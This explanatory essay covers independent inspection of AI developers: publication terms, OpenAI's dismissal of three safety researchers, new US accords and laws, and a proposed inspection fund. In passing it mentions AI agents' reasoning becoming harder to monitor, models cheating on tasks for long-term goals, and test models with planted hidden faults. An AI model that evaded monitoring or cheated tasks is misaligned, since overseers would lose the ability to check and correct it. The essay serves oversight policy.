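Publication has been the hardest term to settle. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI also promised editorial independence. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5.

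Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. Evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because a report could help criminals get around a model's safeguards, and an evaluator who moves between companies could carry trade secrets to a rival. According to Reuters, proposed precautions include having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

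Both precautions have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague whose job is to watch, and an evaluator with only one client depends more on that client. It can also be hard to separate trade secrets from the information inspectors need, because how a developer trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

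Inspectors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied having shared any of the company's intellectual property. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove. All three disputed OpenAI's explanation. According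 to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason.

OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns, and said it strongly agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three, including continued work with outside researchers. METR declined to comment.

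I don't think an outsider can tell from these statements who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but it could also use an accusation of leaking as a pretext for getting rid of a critic. The three said that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would weaken future inspections, because employees who don't know which conversations with METR are allowed will probably have fewer of them.

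Written rules could reduce the problem. A developer could agree with the inspector in advance on which employees may discuss what, and have someone outside the company review any dismissal connected with an inspection. In the evaluators' open letter, more than 200 researchers ask for protection from retaliation as one of their minimum conditions, along with broad access and independent control of findings.

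### The accord and the new laws

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and, according to Reuters, does not specify how the reviews should work. A company could therefore comply by hiring an inspector of its choice under a contract that lets the company edit the report.

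Kalkar and colleagues summarise the laws that several American states have passed on the subject. Many concern *independent verification organisations*, expert bodies that a government would approve to check AI systems.

| Measure | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Companies promise to use an outside auditor or evaluator | Access, funding, publication and enforcement |
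| California SB 813, September 2026 | A state agency approves organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, with approval due by 2028 | No company has to use one |
| California AB 1405, September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | What the audits should examine |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced models need an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 | Which body approves the auditors |

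California will have approved inspectors, but no one will have to hire them. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors who are competent and financially independent of them, though no named body approves these auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported at the time of the accord that no law required outside evaluations. That overlooked the Illinois law, although no audit has to take place before 2028.

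Connecticut is trying an incentive instead. Under its pilot programme, companies that volunteer for verification and pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures concentrate on catastrophic risk. A draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, for instance, would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An inspector working to that standard would have no reason to look for invented court decisions in legal memos. Kalkar and colleagues propose inspecting systems where people use them as well as where companies build them. They have an interest in this, since they work for organisations in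 the evaluation field, which would gain from a wider market. Still, inspectors can learn little from a developer's test of a model about what happens when a court or a hospital starts using it.

### What better terms would look like

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system similar to the Gujarat rules. Developers would have to pay into a common fund. A separate administrator would choose the inspector and pay for completed stages of work, such as delivery of the evidence. The inspector's pay would not depend on whether the result was favourable or how many failures the inspector found. A developer could object to an inspector only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

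| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, summer 2026 | OpenAI | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | METR, but OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic reserves approval of reports by new firms |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR's policy is to take no payment from developers | METR, according to Anthropic |
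| Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues | The fund's administrator | Developers, through a compulsory fund | Every inspection produces a public statement, while confidential details go only to the company and the authorities |

Before testing, the inspector would write a plan listing the questions and the evidence needed to answer them. An oversight body would judge whether the requests for access were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. Inspectors could work in secure rooms where they could read sensitive material but not copy it, and they would lose their approval if they leaked it.

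An inspector could also report that she had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Otherwise, a developer might benefit from withholding records, because an inspector can't report a fault she never sees. The public would learn from such a report that the developer had not passed. METR did something similar when it listed what it could not examine at OpenAI.

Most of the bodies in this plan do not exist yet, and a legislature would have to create them and compel companies to pay into the fund. The fund would also need protection from political pressure, since whoever appoints its administrator gains some influence over who inspects whom.

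Inspectors can have personal and professional ties to developers as well as financial ones. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification. METR disclosed in one report that it shares a building with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such employees. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have encountered the people they inspect. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few people who understand the systems. Disclosing the ties and adding a second inspector from a different background would probably do more good.

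### The inspectors' own doubts

Even an inspector with ideal terms would have to rely on weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results are hard to apply outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, expects tests to become less accurate as testing moves from single models to groups of agents. Mallen still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals, and Conrad Stosz of the research non-profit Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence available.

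Evaluations are weaker when inspectors have too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five working days to test GPT-6 Astra before the model's release, although the voluntary standard SecureBio follows states that an evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days.

A law could guarantee the 20 days, but the delay would matter to developers. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months, so a four-week inspection would take up nearly half of that time. At that release rate, a yearly audit that examined only the newest model would miss about five releases in six.

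Kalkar and colleagues also want independent bodies to test the inspectors. Forensic laboratories already test their analysts on samples with known answers. AI inspectors would be tested on models with planted, hidden faults, like those in auditing games. Until such tests exist, a government can check an inspector's qualifications and finances before approving her, but it won't know how many dangerous models she would pass as safe.
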